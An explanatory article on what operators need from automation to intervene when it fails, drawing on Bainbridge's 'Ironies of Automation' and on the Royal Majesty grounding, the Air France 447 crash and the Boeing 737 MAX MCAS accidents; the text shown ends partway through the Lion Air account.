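# Explainability in safety-critical human-AI teams: how operators intervene when automation fails

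## Why a person is kept as the backup, and what an explanation must do for them

Explainability in safety-critical human-AI teams is the study of what a person needs to learn from an automated system to step in when it fails. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) defines an industry as safety-critical if a malfunction in it can kill or seriously injure people, or seriously harm property or the environment. In such industries, which include aviation, transport, energy and health care, automation now does much of the routine work. An operator, such as a pilot, driver, controller, nurse or remote helper, supervises the automation or works beside it. The research comes partly from human factors, which studies how people perform with machines, and partly from computer science, where "explainable AI" refers to attempts to make the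 outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people.

The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty in 1995 shows the problem in a simple form. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June with 1,509 people aboard. Within about an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. Without a satellite signal, the GPS receiver fell back on dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed, heading and elapsed time but leaves out wind and current. It chirped for under a second, displayed the letters SOL and DR, and went on sending positions to the autopilot, which steered by them. Wind and sea slowly pushed the ship off its track. The following evening it hit a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where the officers on watch thought they were. Nobody was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) puts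 the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

An automation failure, in the broad sense this accident calls for, is any case in which the automation stops, does the wrong thing or misses something it should have handled, with or without a warning. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), an urgent letter to shipping bodies two months after the grounding, called this failure "silent". After the failure, the operator should have returned to manual control, doing by hand the task the automation had failed to do.

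An operator is *in the loop* when the automation waits for the operator's decision before it acts, and *on the loop* when the automation acts by itself while the operator watches and can step in. The Royal Majesty's officers were on the loop. Usage varies, and *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes keeping a driver "in the loop" of a partly automated car that steers without waiting for approval. The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information through advising to acting.

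Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. The officers had a clear but mistaken picture of their situation. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, then blue and white water ahead. An expected buoy never appeared. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing, because the map display showed the ship on its track. This is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output, or its lack of warnings, despite contrary evidence. The NTSB described the officers as "sailing the map display". The term "automation bias" describes what they did but doesn't settle who was at fault. The NTSB spread the blame across the officers' overreliance, the company's training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's inaction.

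A human backup is a person the design relies on to recover the situation when a technical part fails. Human oversight is a broader term, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of an AI system, requiring people both to monitor the system and to intervene. The paper distinguishes handover, where a person takes over because the system has failed or reached its limits, from error detection, where a person has to spot bad behaviour and decide whether to override it. It also warns of an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so.

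### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and flight decks, argued that people are kept in automated systems partly because automating some modes of operation can cost more than the product justifies, and because the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human in them. Nobody knows how to automate everything, either. In factories, according to *Motion Priority Optimization Framework towards Automated and Teleoperated Robot Cooperation* (2023), software increasingly detects and diagnoses faults, but the robot controllers used for physical recovery can mostly handle only specific errors, so workers still have to help. European law has since added a requirement for human oversight of high-risk AI.

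Bainbridge argues that a designer who regards operators as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks, which were not chosen for how well people do them, are monitoring the automation and taking over, or calling someone who can, when it fails.

Operators need skill to take over, but automation removes the practice that maintains it. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators brought a plant to a new output level smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators made the output swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has only monitored a plant for a long time may control it like an inexperienced operator. Knowledge also fades, because people best recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.

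Operators also need to know the current state of the process. In manual plants, they would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't get that preparation. Because something is already wrong by then, the operator needs more skill than usual but now has less.

Monitoring is no easier for operators. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies going back to 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The system therefore needs alarms, but someone must still notice when an alarm fails. The classic remedy is to make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The Royal Majesty's officers, for example, plotted the ship's position by hand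 every hour, as the master required, using coordinates copied from a screen that also displayed SOL and DR. None of them registered the letters until the ship was aground, when the crew saw them immediately.

Even an attentive operator cannot check in real time that a computer is following its rules correctly if it decides faster than a person and weighs more variables. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this task impossible, since the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job.

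She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. Because the most successful systems rarely need a person, they may need the most spending on training. She also wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because automation that compensates smoothly for a growing fault can hide it until it can no longer be controlled. The cruise line's replacement GPS receiver follows this rule by blanking its position data when it loses the satellites, which should set off the autopilot's alarm at once.

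The paper is an argument supported by citations, not an experiment, and its description of monitoring as "humanly impossible" is too strong for a driver or a ship's officer, who has more to look at than a steady dial. Some of the studies it cites have mixed results. In one, control was better by hand when there was a single loop to manage, but better with an autopilot in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator. The paper's main point has held up, though. By 1997 the NTSB could cite laboratory experiments and several aviation accidents in which people monitored automation badly. This evidence doesn't prove that a given operator will fail, or that the same ship would have been safer without an autopilot.

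### Explanation, transparency and interpretability

If people take over with rusty skills and little awareness of the situation, information from the machine has to make up some of the difference. In *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024) reviewed 30 surveys of the field and found no consistent use of terms for that information. One workable set of definitions is as follows. An explanation is information on why the system did, advised or stopped doing something. A display is transparent if it shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. The underlying model is interpretable if a person can follow how its inputs lead to its outputs.

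The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes transparency from explainability by timing. Display transparency helps operators understand the system's actions as they happen, while explainability helps them understand afterward the reasoning behind an action or recommendation. The report's expert committee believes that in fast-moving situations, operators will base decisions mainly on the live display, while explanations will help later by improving their mental model (a working idea of how the system behaves). When operators have time to read, both can help directly.

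The committee offers this as opinion and notes that researchers disagree. Some expect live displays to matter more as systems learn and change, because operators' mental models will go out of date. Others think that people in demanding military settings will be too overloaded to review the system at all, so the information has to reach them in training or a debriefing.

Interpretability matters less here than its prominence in computer science might suggest. Dead reckoning is a very interpretable computation, and any officer on the Royal Majesty could have done it with a pencil, but the officers did not know that the receiver was doing it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy built from 695 documented incidents with AI agents (software that carries out tasks for a user), similarly reports that what a person could know, see, stop and undo depended on how the agent was deployed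 rather than on the model it ran on. An opaque model was evidently not the only obstacle in these incidents, or even the usual one, though documented incidents are not a random sample of failures.

### Four jobs for an explanation

Someone who has to intervene must notice the failure, find its cause, choose a response and carry it out. Information that helps with one of these steps may not help with the next. Bainbridge cites a 1981 list of the advice a computer can give an operator, which covers underlying causes, relative importance, alternative actions and how to carry them out. The list is close to these four steps, except that it starts after someone has noticed the failure.

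Nobody on the Royal Majesty noticed the failure, though the receiver signaled it in four ways. It chirped, showed letters on its screen, marked its position data as invalid, and closed a switch that could have driven an external alarm. The autopilot's software did not check the mark, and nobody had connected an alarm to the switch. The receiver stood on a chart table behind a wall, about 15 feet behind the console where the officers worked. If one of them had noticed, the other three jobs would have been easy, because the ship had a second, working position receiver and the autopilot could accept its data.

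Wang and colleagues tried to help 48 drivers in a simulator notice silent failures, using a display projected onto the view ahead. Some drivers saw coloured boxes around whatever the car had detected, some saw a green line for the path it planned over the next three to five seconds, some saw both, and a comparison group saw neither. Each driver then met six hazards that the car failed to handle, with no alarm. For example, a pedestrian might step out with no box around them, or the green line might run straight through them. The analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by improving situation awareness. The boxes raised awareness most, and the planned path raised trust most. But the drivers rated their own awareness, they were young (27.5 on average), and the researchers designed the overlays to make the fault visible. A missing box may be much harder to notice on a dull road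 after months without a failure.

Information can also make people feel better informed without improving their awareness of the situation. In *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021) compared eight ways of presenting information at a takeover request with a baseline that had none, in an online study of 225 people. Participants' subjective ratings went up, but abstract information did not improve their objective situation awareness.

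The best evidence here on what helps people find the cause of a failure and choose a response comes from a study of a simulated kitchen robot. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) showed non-experts the robot halted by an error while moving an object from a table to a counter. One group got no explanation. A second read only which action had failed ("Robot could not find the object"), and a third also read why (the object was hidden from view). Two more groups read either the second or the third group's message, plus the last step the robot had completed. People were best at identifying both the cause and the remedy when they had the reason and the last completed step together. Knowing only which action had failed was not enough. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), an earlier version of the work, also found that giving the reason significantly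 improved people's choice of recovery action.

That result comes from favorable conditions. The robot had stopped, it had correctly identified its own fault, and an ordinary person could understand the remedy. None of this is true when a fast-moving system fails silently. Field evidence is also scarce. When Bach and colleagues searched for empirical studies of people using AI in safety-critical industries, published between 2011 and April 2023, only 13 of 481 search results met their criteria.

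Explanations help least with the last job, performing the solution. Das and colleagues asked people to identify a solution, not to perform it under pressure. Bainbridge observes that operators who follow advice react more slowly and less smoothly than those who can work out the sequence of actions themselves. If the operator only follows instructions, a machine could do so more reliably. A display can show which controls still respond and how much margin remains, but it cannot give the operator practice in performing the actions.

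An explanation that arrives after the event does none of the four jobs. The NTSB's report explains the grounding in detail, including the loose cable and the data format, but it appeared almost two years later. It was useful to shipowners and designers, and perhaps to the next crew, but it came too late to help this crew change course. Even an excellent explanation is also too late for a pilot if it arrives after three minutes and the emergency lasts two.

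### Redundancy, and what happens if everything stops

A person is only one kind of backup. Redundancy means having more than one way of performing a function, so that one failure does not end it: a second sensor, a second computer, a second pilot. Its appeal is arithmetical. If several channels fail independently of one another, with chances p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ over some period, then

P(all fail) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

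If two receivers each fail on one voyage in a thousand and their failures are independent, both will fail on one voyage in a million. Independent means that one receiver's failure doesn't change the other's chance of failing. Otherwise, the chance of losing both is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. If both depend on the same part, this second number can be close to 1, and the pair is hardly better than a single receiver. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several redundant parts together.

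The Royal Majesty's autopilot had a check of this kind. It calculated its own dead-reckoned position and sounded an alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. This comparison was useful only while the GPS had satellites. Once the receiver fell back on dead reckoning, both calculations took speed and heading from the same instruments, so the two positions agreed almost perfectly while the ship drifted 17 miles. The ship also carried an independent source, a receiver for the land-based radio system Loran-C, which gave the correct position at the grounding site. The autopilot could use only one receiver at a time, and the second officer regarded Loran-C as a spare in case the GPS failed. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two that afternoon and found them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that the crew did no deliberate cross-checking.

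The same calculation should include the chance that a person misses an error when the machine has failed. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine fails once in a thousand voyages and an officer overlooks one position error in a hundred. Multiplying gives one disaster in 100,000 voyages. But if the failure leaves a plausible position on the screen, and officers then miss it half the time, the rate is one in 2,000, fifty times higher.

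Reliable automation can make operators more likely to miss a failure when one occurs. The NTSB thought that three and a half years of dependable GPS may have persuaded the officers that a second source was unnecessary. A more reliable machine can still be safer if its failure rate falls by a larger factor than the operator's miss rate rises, but nobody can assume that the miss rate has stayed the same.

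Whether a system can stop safely also affects how much it relies on the person. The kitchen robot halts and waits. When shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge advises doing it automatically and letting people work out the cause at leisure. An aircraft in the air has to keep working through the failure, and so does any process that someone must stabilise rather than switch off. Engineers call designs that can stop safely fail-safe and those that must keep working fail-operational. Many systems fall somewhere between. A car can stop, for example, but where it stops matters a great deal. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes software incidents in which people also needed something in between, with controls short of switching the agent off or delegating fully to it, but few interfaces had them.

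Bainbridge ties the choice of backup to the time available. If the process can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, manual shutdown is usable. If a failure unfolds within a few seconds, only a reliable automatic response will do. Where that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concludes that nobody should build the process. For failures between these extremes, drilled responses can give operators more time, provided they practise often on a realistic simulator. Remote supervision adds to the time pressure. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), on autonomous ships, warns that sensor data may arrive faster than an operator ashore can absorb it, and that the operator may miss a brief opportunity to retake control.

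Any failure that a person was there to catch therefore raises four questions: what failed, what the system showed the operator, how much time there was, and what other backup existed. The time is easy to overestimate. The Royal Majesty's officers had about 33 and a half hours after the cable came loose, but they would have had perhaps 40 minutes after the first alarm that could have reached them, and only if somebody had changed the depth alarm from its harbour setting of zero to the usual 3 metres.

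## Air France 447: redundant sensors that failed together

Air France 447, an overnight flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. The aircraft was an Airbus A330, in which computers translate the pilots' stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Search teams took almost two years to find the wreck, 3,900 metres down, and raised the flight recorders in May 2011. The recordings are the main evidence in the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French bureau that investigates civil aviation accidents.

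On the Royal Majesty, the position source failed quietly and the officers missed it for more than a day. When the A330's speed sensors failed, an alarm sounded at once, and within 11 seconds one of the pilots correctly said that they had lost the speed readings. The aircraft still hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

### From the first alarm to the sea

The captain had left the cockpit for his rest break at about 2:02 UTC, and two co-pilots remained. The pilot flying, in the right seat, was 32 and had 807 hours on the type. The pilot monitoring, in the left seat, was 37 and had 4,479 hours on the type. The autopilot had been on since a few minutes after take-off, and the aircraft was now cruising at 35,000 feet in cloud and light turbulence.

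A wing stalls, or loses lift, when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose. The flight director is a pair of crossbars on each pilot's main display that show which way to steer. BEA reconstructed the sequence as follows.

| Time (UTC) | What the aircraft and crew did | What the pilots saw and heard |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects and a gust rolls the aircraft to the right. The pilot flying takes over and pulls the nose up. | Disconnection alarm; the left speed display drops from about 275 knots to 60 |
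| 2:10:08 to 2:10:16 | Automatic thrust control disconnects. The nose keeps rising. | The crossbars vanish; two stall warnings, each under a second long |
| 2:10:17 to 2:10:36 | The aircraft climbs to about 37,000 feet. The monitoring pilot reads out fault messages and asks his colleague several times to descend. | The crossbars return, vanish and return again; the left speed display recovers, at 223 knots |
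| 2:10:51 | The pilot flying selects take-off thrust and pulls the nose up again. | A stall warning that lasts 54 seconds; vibration soon after |
| About 2:11:06 | The aircraft nears its peak of about 38,000 feet. | All three speed displays agree again, at about 185 knots |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. | Within seconds the speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops |
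| 2:12:02 | Thrust is at idle. | Both pilots say they have no valid displays |
| About 2:12:17 | The pilot flying pushes the nose down. | The speeds come back, and so does the stall warning |
| 2:14:17 | The fall continues. | Ground proximity warnings: "sink rate", then "pull up" |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea with its nose 16 degrees up. | |

The original fault made the left speed display wrong for 29 seconds, and all three displays were correct again about a minute after the first alarm. By then the long stall warning had been sounding for about 15 seconds. BEA also simulated the first 54 seconds without any input from the pilot flying. The simulated aircraft gradually rolled left, but its pitch and altitude hardly changed.

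### Three channels in one cloud

An airliner calculates its airspeed from two pressures. A Pitot probe, a tube facing into the airflow, measures the pressure of the oncoming air, while sensors on the fuselage measure the static pressure of the air around the aircraft. A larger difference between the two means a higher speed. If something blocks the tube, the difference shrinks and the calculated speed falls, even though the aircraft has not slowed down.

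The A330 has three Pitot probes. Each supplies its own computer, and each has a separate controller for the heating that keeps it free of ice. A broken heater, cable or computer would therefore disable only one channel and leave the other two working. A standby instrument also displays speed. It bypasses the three computers but uses the third channel's probe, so it is not an independent check on that channel.

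Ice crystals defeated these protections because all three probes were flying through the same air. Crystals bounce off the outside of a probe but can enter the tube. If they arrive faster than the heater can melt them and the drain holes can clear them, they build up and block the tube. The blockage usually clears after a minute or two. Air France's A330s had come with one probe model, the Thales C16195AA, so the three probes on an aircraft were likely to tolerate crystals about equally well.

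According to BEA, the speed fell on channel 2 between 2:10:03.5 and 2:10:05, on channel 1 at 2:10:04 and on channel 3 at 2:10:07. The channels did not all stay wrong for the whole period, but a shared cause does not require them to. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, includes a nuclear industry definition of common-cause failure covering faults that coincide or occur "within a short time interval".

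Certification had not ruled out several probes icing up at once. The regulation's icing tests used supercooled water droplets, at altitudes up to 30,000 feet and temperatures down to −40°C. Airbus had added its own tests with ice crystals, which it assumed were 1 mm in diameter, but no wind tunnel could reproduce all the conditions a crew might meet. Between February 2005 and March 2009, Airbus learned of 16 incidents in cruise in which water or ice had possibly blocked at least two probes, 12 of them since the start of 2008. It rated the hazard "major", which meant relying on trained crews to handle it. The European regulator EASA concluded in March 2009 that it did not need to order airlines to change the probes. In April, Airbus offered Air France an in-service trial of a newer probe.

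### How the computers reacted

The flight control computers normally use the middle one of the three speeds. If one strays too far from the other two, they reject it and average the others. If those two then diverge, they reject both and switch from "normal law", the usual rules for responding to stick movements, to "alternate law". They make the same switch if the speed in use drops by more than 30 knots in a second.

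Normal law keeps the aircraft below the stalling angle even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Alternate law replaces this protection with a stall warning. The autopilot and automatic thrust run on other computers, which need at least two valid channels. Within about five seconds of the first blockage, the pilots had to fly the aircraft by hand and could now stall it.

There is a good argument for withdrawing the automation here. A majority vote protects against one bad channel, but two channels blocked in the same way can agree on a false speed and outvote the good one. The BEA studied 13 earlier airspeed incidents on A330s and closely related A340s. In two of them, the autopilot came back on while two speeds agreed but were both wrong. An autopilot using false speeds may make control movements that do not suit the aircraft's real speed.

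### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Some assumed numbers show how much a shared cause takes away from redundancy. Suppose that each speed channel fails on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three on the same flight is

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001

or one in a billion. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from causes that strike all the channels together. Engineers call this share β (beta), and *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology* (2024) describes the beta-factor model as the best known and most widely used way to put a number on common-cause failure. If p is the failure rate of one channel, the chance of a triple failure is

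P(all three fail) ≈ [(1 − β) × p]³ + β × p

= (0.95 × 0.001)³ + (0.05 × 0.001)

≈ 0.00005

That is 5 in 100,000, or 50,000 times the figure for independent channels. The cubed term, which represents three independent failures, contributes less than one in a billion. Nearly all of the risk comes from the common-cause term. Adding a fourth identical channel would not change that term, but halving β would halve the risk.

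Losing two of the three channels was enough to disconnect the A330's autopilot. If the channels failed independently, at least two would fail on about 3 flights in a million. The shared cause raises that to about 53 in a million, so it accounts for most of these failures too.

The 5% is an average over all flights, but the risk depends on the weather. Hardly any probe failures in clear air would come from ice, while a pilot who has just lost one channel in a dense cloud of ice crystals should expect to lose the others. The model also oversimplifies by assuming that a shared cause always disables every channel, when ice can block two probes and leave the third working.

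### Diverse channels, and their limits

The usual remedy is diversity, which means building the redundant channels differently so that a single cause is less likely to make them all fail. *The Importance of Diversity for Redundant Safeguards*, a technical note from the consultancy Primatech, argues for this approach in the process industries.

The smallest step toward diversity would have been to fit probes from different makers. Goodrich also had a probe certified for the A330, and in November 2008 Air France suggested fitting it because it seemed more reliable. But both makers' probes are heated tubes, and they would have flown through the same cloud. In 2001 the French authorities had ordered airlines to replace an earlier Goodrich model on the A330 after speed readings fluctuated or disappeared, most likely because of ice crystals or water. Probes from two makers might block at different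 moments, which would lower β, but finding out by how much would require testing them in the right kind of cloud.

A channel that works on a different physical principle gives better protection. Satellite positioning and inertial sensors measure speed over the ground without using air pressure. BEA worked through an example in which ice makes an A330's indicated speed drop from Mach 0.8 to Mach 0.3. The aircraft's systems then calculate that a 30-knot headwind has become a 249-knot tailwind. A computer could recognise the fault from such an absurd wind change, but it could not recover the exact airspeed, because speed over the ground equals airspeed only when there is no wind. Readings from sources that measure different things also never match exactly, so a designer has to allow some mismatch, and errors smaller than that allowance can go undetected.

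Air France 447 did have a diverse backup for its airspeed sensors. At a given weight and altitude, a known nose angle and thrust setting produce a known speed, and the A330 measures its nose angle without the Pitot probes. Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed depends on this. The pilots turn off the autopilot, flight director and automatic thrust, set a nose angle and thrust from memory (a nose angle of 5 degrees in cruise), and then look up more precise values in a table. The crew had to realise that they needed this backup and then select it themselves.

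### What the displays left out

The autopilot's disconnection partly met Bainbridge's rule that automatic systems should fail obviously. The pilots knew immediately that the autopilot had disconnected, but nothing on the displays showed why.

An A330 lists faults on a central screen that has room for seven lines. If there are more, an arrow appears, and the crew must deal with the top messages and clear them to see the rest. The messages that followed the icing reported its consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and automatic thrust and the change to alternate law. When the autopilot disconnected, the screen showed no message that the speed measurements disagreed. The check in the flight control computers that triggered alternate law was named "PITOT PROBE", a usable diagnosis that the aircraft did not show the pilots.

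The monitoring pilot noticed the symptom unaided from the speed displays, but neither pilot connected it with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. In the terms of the previous section, they had noticed the failure and identified part of its cause but did not go on to a response. The procedure's name could also discourage crews from using it. Some crews in similar incidents told BEA that they had seen no reason to use the procedure because they were certain their airspeed was wrong, not merely in doubt about it.

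The flight director made things worse. Its crossbars disappear when fewer than two speed channels are valid and return automatically when two channels agree again, unless the crew has switched them off. They returned four times in the first 42 seconds. From 2:10:26 to 2:10:36 they directed a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, and from 2:10:47 to 2:11:40 a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, with the stall warning sounding for most of the second period. The flight recorder stored only whether the bars were showing, so BEA had to recalculate their positions, with varying accuracy. It is unclear whether the pilot was following them. Still, when a display disappears during a fault and then returns, its return suggests that it is working again.

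The stall warning had a more serious defect. The vanes that measure the angle of attack are unreliable in weak airflow, so the designers tried to prevent false warnings by having the computers treat the vanes' readings as invalid when all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. In the deep stall, the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, and the warning stopped while the angle of attack was above 40 degrees. When the pilot flying then correctly pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid and the warning came back. To a pilot trying things to see what helped, pushing the nose down would have seemed to make the situation worse.

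The stall warning that replaced the lost stall protection relied partly on the same probes whose failure had removed that protection. Ice had already interfered with the warning once, because its threshold depends on Mach number. With all three probes blocked, the computers used a threshold of about 10 degrees, far above the angle of attack at the time. BEA calculated that the second of the two short warnings should have lasted about two seconds longer and that a third should have followed.

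The A330 also did not display its angle of attack to the pilots. An arrow beside the speed scale predicts the speed ten seconds ahead. Around the time the long stall warning began, this arrow probably indicated an acceleration, because a probe had just unfrozen and its reading had jumped.

### Crew or cockpit

The BEA does not assign blame, but most of the causes it lists concern the pilots. After the blocked probes, it lists the pilots' inappropriate control inputs, their failure to connect the lost airspeed readings with the relevant procedure, their slow and insufficient correction of the flight path, and their failure to recognise the approach to the stall and then the stall itself.

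The earlier incidents support this emphasis. In all 13, the aircraft stayed within its safe range of speed and altitude, and apart from deliberate descents, its altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. Those crews had also lost their autopilot, their flight directors had also disappeared and returned, and nine of the crews heard stall warnings. Most held a cruising attitude or descended slightly. On Air France 447, the pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds. Although a colleague had told him that they were climbing, he kept pulling back during a stall warning that lasted almost a minute. The colleague briefly took the controls at 2:11:37, but the pilot flying took them back without saying anything.

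The same incidents are also the best evidence that the cockpit design and the training were at fault. The recorded data and crew accounts contain no sign that any of the 13 crews applied the procedure on which the safety case relied. Four crews did not identify the fault as unreliable airspeed. In a wider set of 17 reports, crews said the situation was hard to analyse, and many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with the other indications. If trained crews repeatedly leave out a step, it is probably badly designed. However, these flights are an imperfect comparison because all of them landed, some data were missing, and none reached the deep stall in which the A330's warning became misleading.

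BEA's human factors group listed four conditions for expecting a crew to cope. The signs of trouble must be noticeable and credible, the crew must be able to identify the problem quickly, the immediate actions must be automatic from practice, and nothing else in the cockpit may suggest a different action. Air France 447 met the first condition in part and arguably none of the others. The group also cited research in which people busy with a demanding visual task stopped taking in sounds, which may be why neither pilot mentioned the long warning.

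Training had not filled the gap. Each of the three pilots had practised unreliable airspeed once in an A330 simulator during the previous 15 months. The exercise was set just after take-off, used the pitch and thrust values for that phase, and ran in normal law with no alarms. Air France pilots said they knew it was coming. The three pilots had trained for stalls at low altitude when they qualified on the smaller A320, but neither the A330 course nor the yearly refreshers repeated that training. The written guidance was inconsistent. A 2004 Airbus bulletin listed an "undue stall warning" among the possible symptoms of false airspeed, while Air France's briefing booklet listed the stall warning as an aid to handling false airspeed.

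On this evidence, the pilot's handling best explains how the aircraft entered the stall, since other crews with much the same displays did not climb into one. The displays do more to explain why the three pilots did not recover. Two of them had 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the long stall warning. The captain arrived almost as that warning stopped, so the clearest clue to the aircraft's state was gone by the time he could help.

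### What changed

BEA made 41 recommendations to authorities in France, Europe, the United States, Brazil and Senegal and to the UN's civil aviation body. They cover pilot training, simulators and the captain's relief, as well as certification and cockpit ergonomics. By the time the report appeared, Air France had changed its maintenance, equipment and crew training, Airbus had also made changes, and EASA had taken certification measures and begun work on new rules.

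In 2006, before the accident, EASA began working on a requirement for manufacturers to define minimum pilot training as part of an aircraft's certification. Airlines would have to follow a core part of that training. Without this requirement, EASA could assume during certification that crews would know the procedure, while each airline decided how crews practised it.

More training also has practical limits. Simulators reproduce an aircraft's behaviour from flight-test data, which at the time stopped at the edge of normal flight. Pilots could practise the approach to a stall, but beyond that point the simulator no longer behaved like the aircraft. Surprise is also hard to rehearse, because trainees soon tell each other about the scenario.

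## Boeing 737 MAX: the pilot as backup to a single sensor

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near the town of Ejere on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On each aircraft, a single sensor gave false readings while the matching sensor on the other side kept working, whereas Air France 447 had lost three speed sensors in the same cloud. An automatic function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down on both flights because it used only the faulty sensor. In its safety assessment, Boeing had counted on the pilots to stop MCAS.

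### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash (KNKT, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019), Boeing found during early design that the engines and their housings would probably worsen the aircraft's handling at high angles of attack. Certification rules do not allow the controls to feel lighter as the aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, partly to meet this rule and partly to make the MAX handle enough like the previous model that pilots would not need simulator training.

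MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust its angle, or trim it, with switches on the control wheel so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. MCAS could run only when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were up and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold. It then turned the stabiliser to push the nose down. MCAS stopped if the pilots used their trim switches, but started again five seconds later if the measured angle was still too high. A sensor stuck on a high reading could therefore keep the cycle going indefinitely, and the pilots' normal response, trimming the nose back up, reset it each time.

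Boeing originally limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement, out of a possible 4.2 degrees nose-down. In March 2016, after flight tests, it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds. At that limit, two uncorrected activations would move the stabiliser to its stop. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts automatic nose-down trim on a 737, but Boeing had to disable that feature while MCAS was active.

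The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors and two flight control computers, and each computer read the sensor on its own side. One computer ran MCAS on each flight, and the two alternated between flights, starting with the left one whenever the aircraft was powered up. MCAS did not compare the two sensors' readings.

### Lion Air 610

An engineer in Denpasar had replaced the aircraft's left sensor the day before the crash. The replacement was misaligned by about 21 degrees, which the installation test should have revealed. The engineer said the test had been satisfactory, but the photographs he offered as evidence showed a different aircraft.

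As the aircraft lifted off from Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, activated and stayed on for almost the whole flight. The displays showed that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings differed, and a light indicated a fault in the system that gives the controls their feel. The one bad sensor caused all of these alerts, but none of them identified it as the source.

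When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS ran for ten seconds. They extended the flaps again, which should have kept MCAS off, but retracted them about two minutes later. The voice recorder picked up no discussion of the second retraction. Over the next six minutes MCAS ran more than 20 times, and the captain trimmed the nose back up each time.

Meanwhile, the first officer was trying to run the checklist for unreliable airspeed. He took more than a minute to find it and at one point told the captain that it didn't exist. Air traffic control, which knew only of a "flight control problem", kept giving him new headings. The captain called for an engineer in the cockpit. Neither pilot declared an emergency.

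The captain never told the first officer how much he was having to trim. Bainbridge had warned that automation can hide a growing fault by smoothly compensating for it, and the captain's trimming hid this one in the same way. The first officer took over an aircraft that had stayed roughly level for several minutes, and he trimmed in bursts too short to cancel MCAS. The stabiliser setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3. The force of his pull rose from 65 pounds to 93 and was later recorded at 103, above the 75-pound certification limit for a short two-handed pull. The first officer said twice that the aircraft was flying down, and the captain, who was talking to the controller, answered "it's ok". The flight data recording ended 60 seconds after the first officer said "I have control".

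### Two other crews with the same fault

A different Lion Air crew had flown the same aircraft with the same misaligned sensor the night before, and had the same stick shaker warning and disagreeing displays. MCAS activated 12 times over 3 minutes and 40 seconds before the crew found that they could stop it from moving the stabiliser with two cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. The pilots then set the trim by turning a wheel by hand. The captain switched the motor back on, saw the problem return, switched it off again and flew on to Jakarta.

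His report mentioned the airspeed and altitude disagreements but not the stick shaker, the cutout switches or the difficulty of controlling the aircraft. The crew of flight 610 therefore took off without knowing that the cutout switches had helped the earlier crew. KNKT thinks the earlier crew may also have had an advantage because an engineer had briefed them on the recent repairs before take-off.

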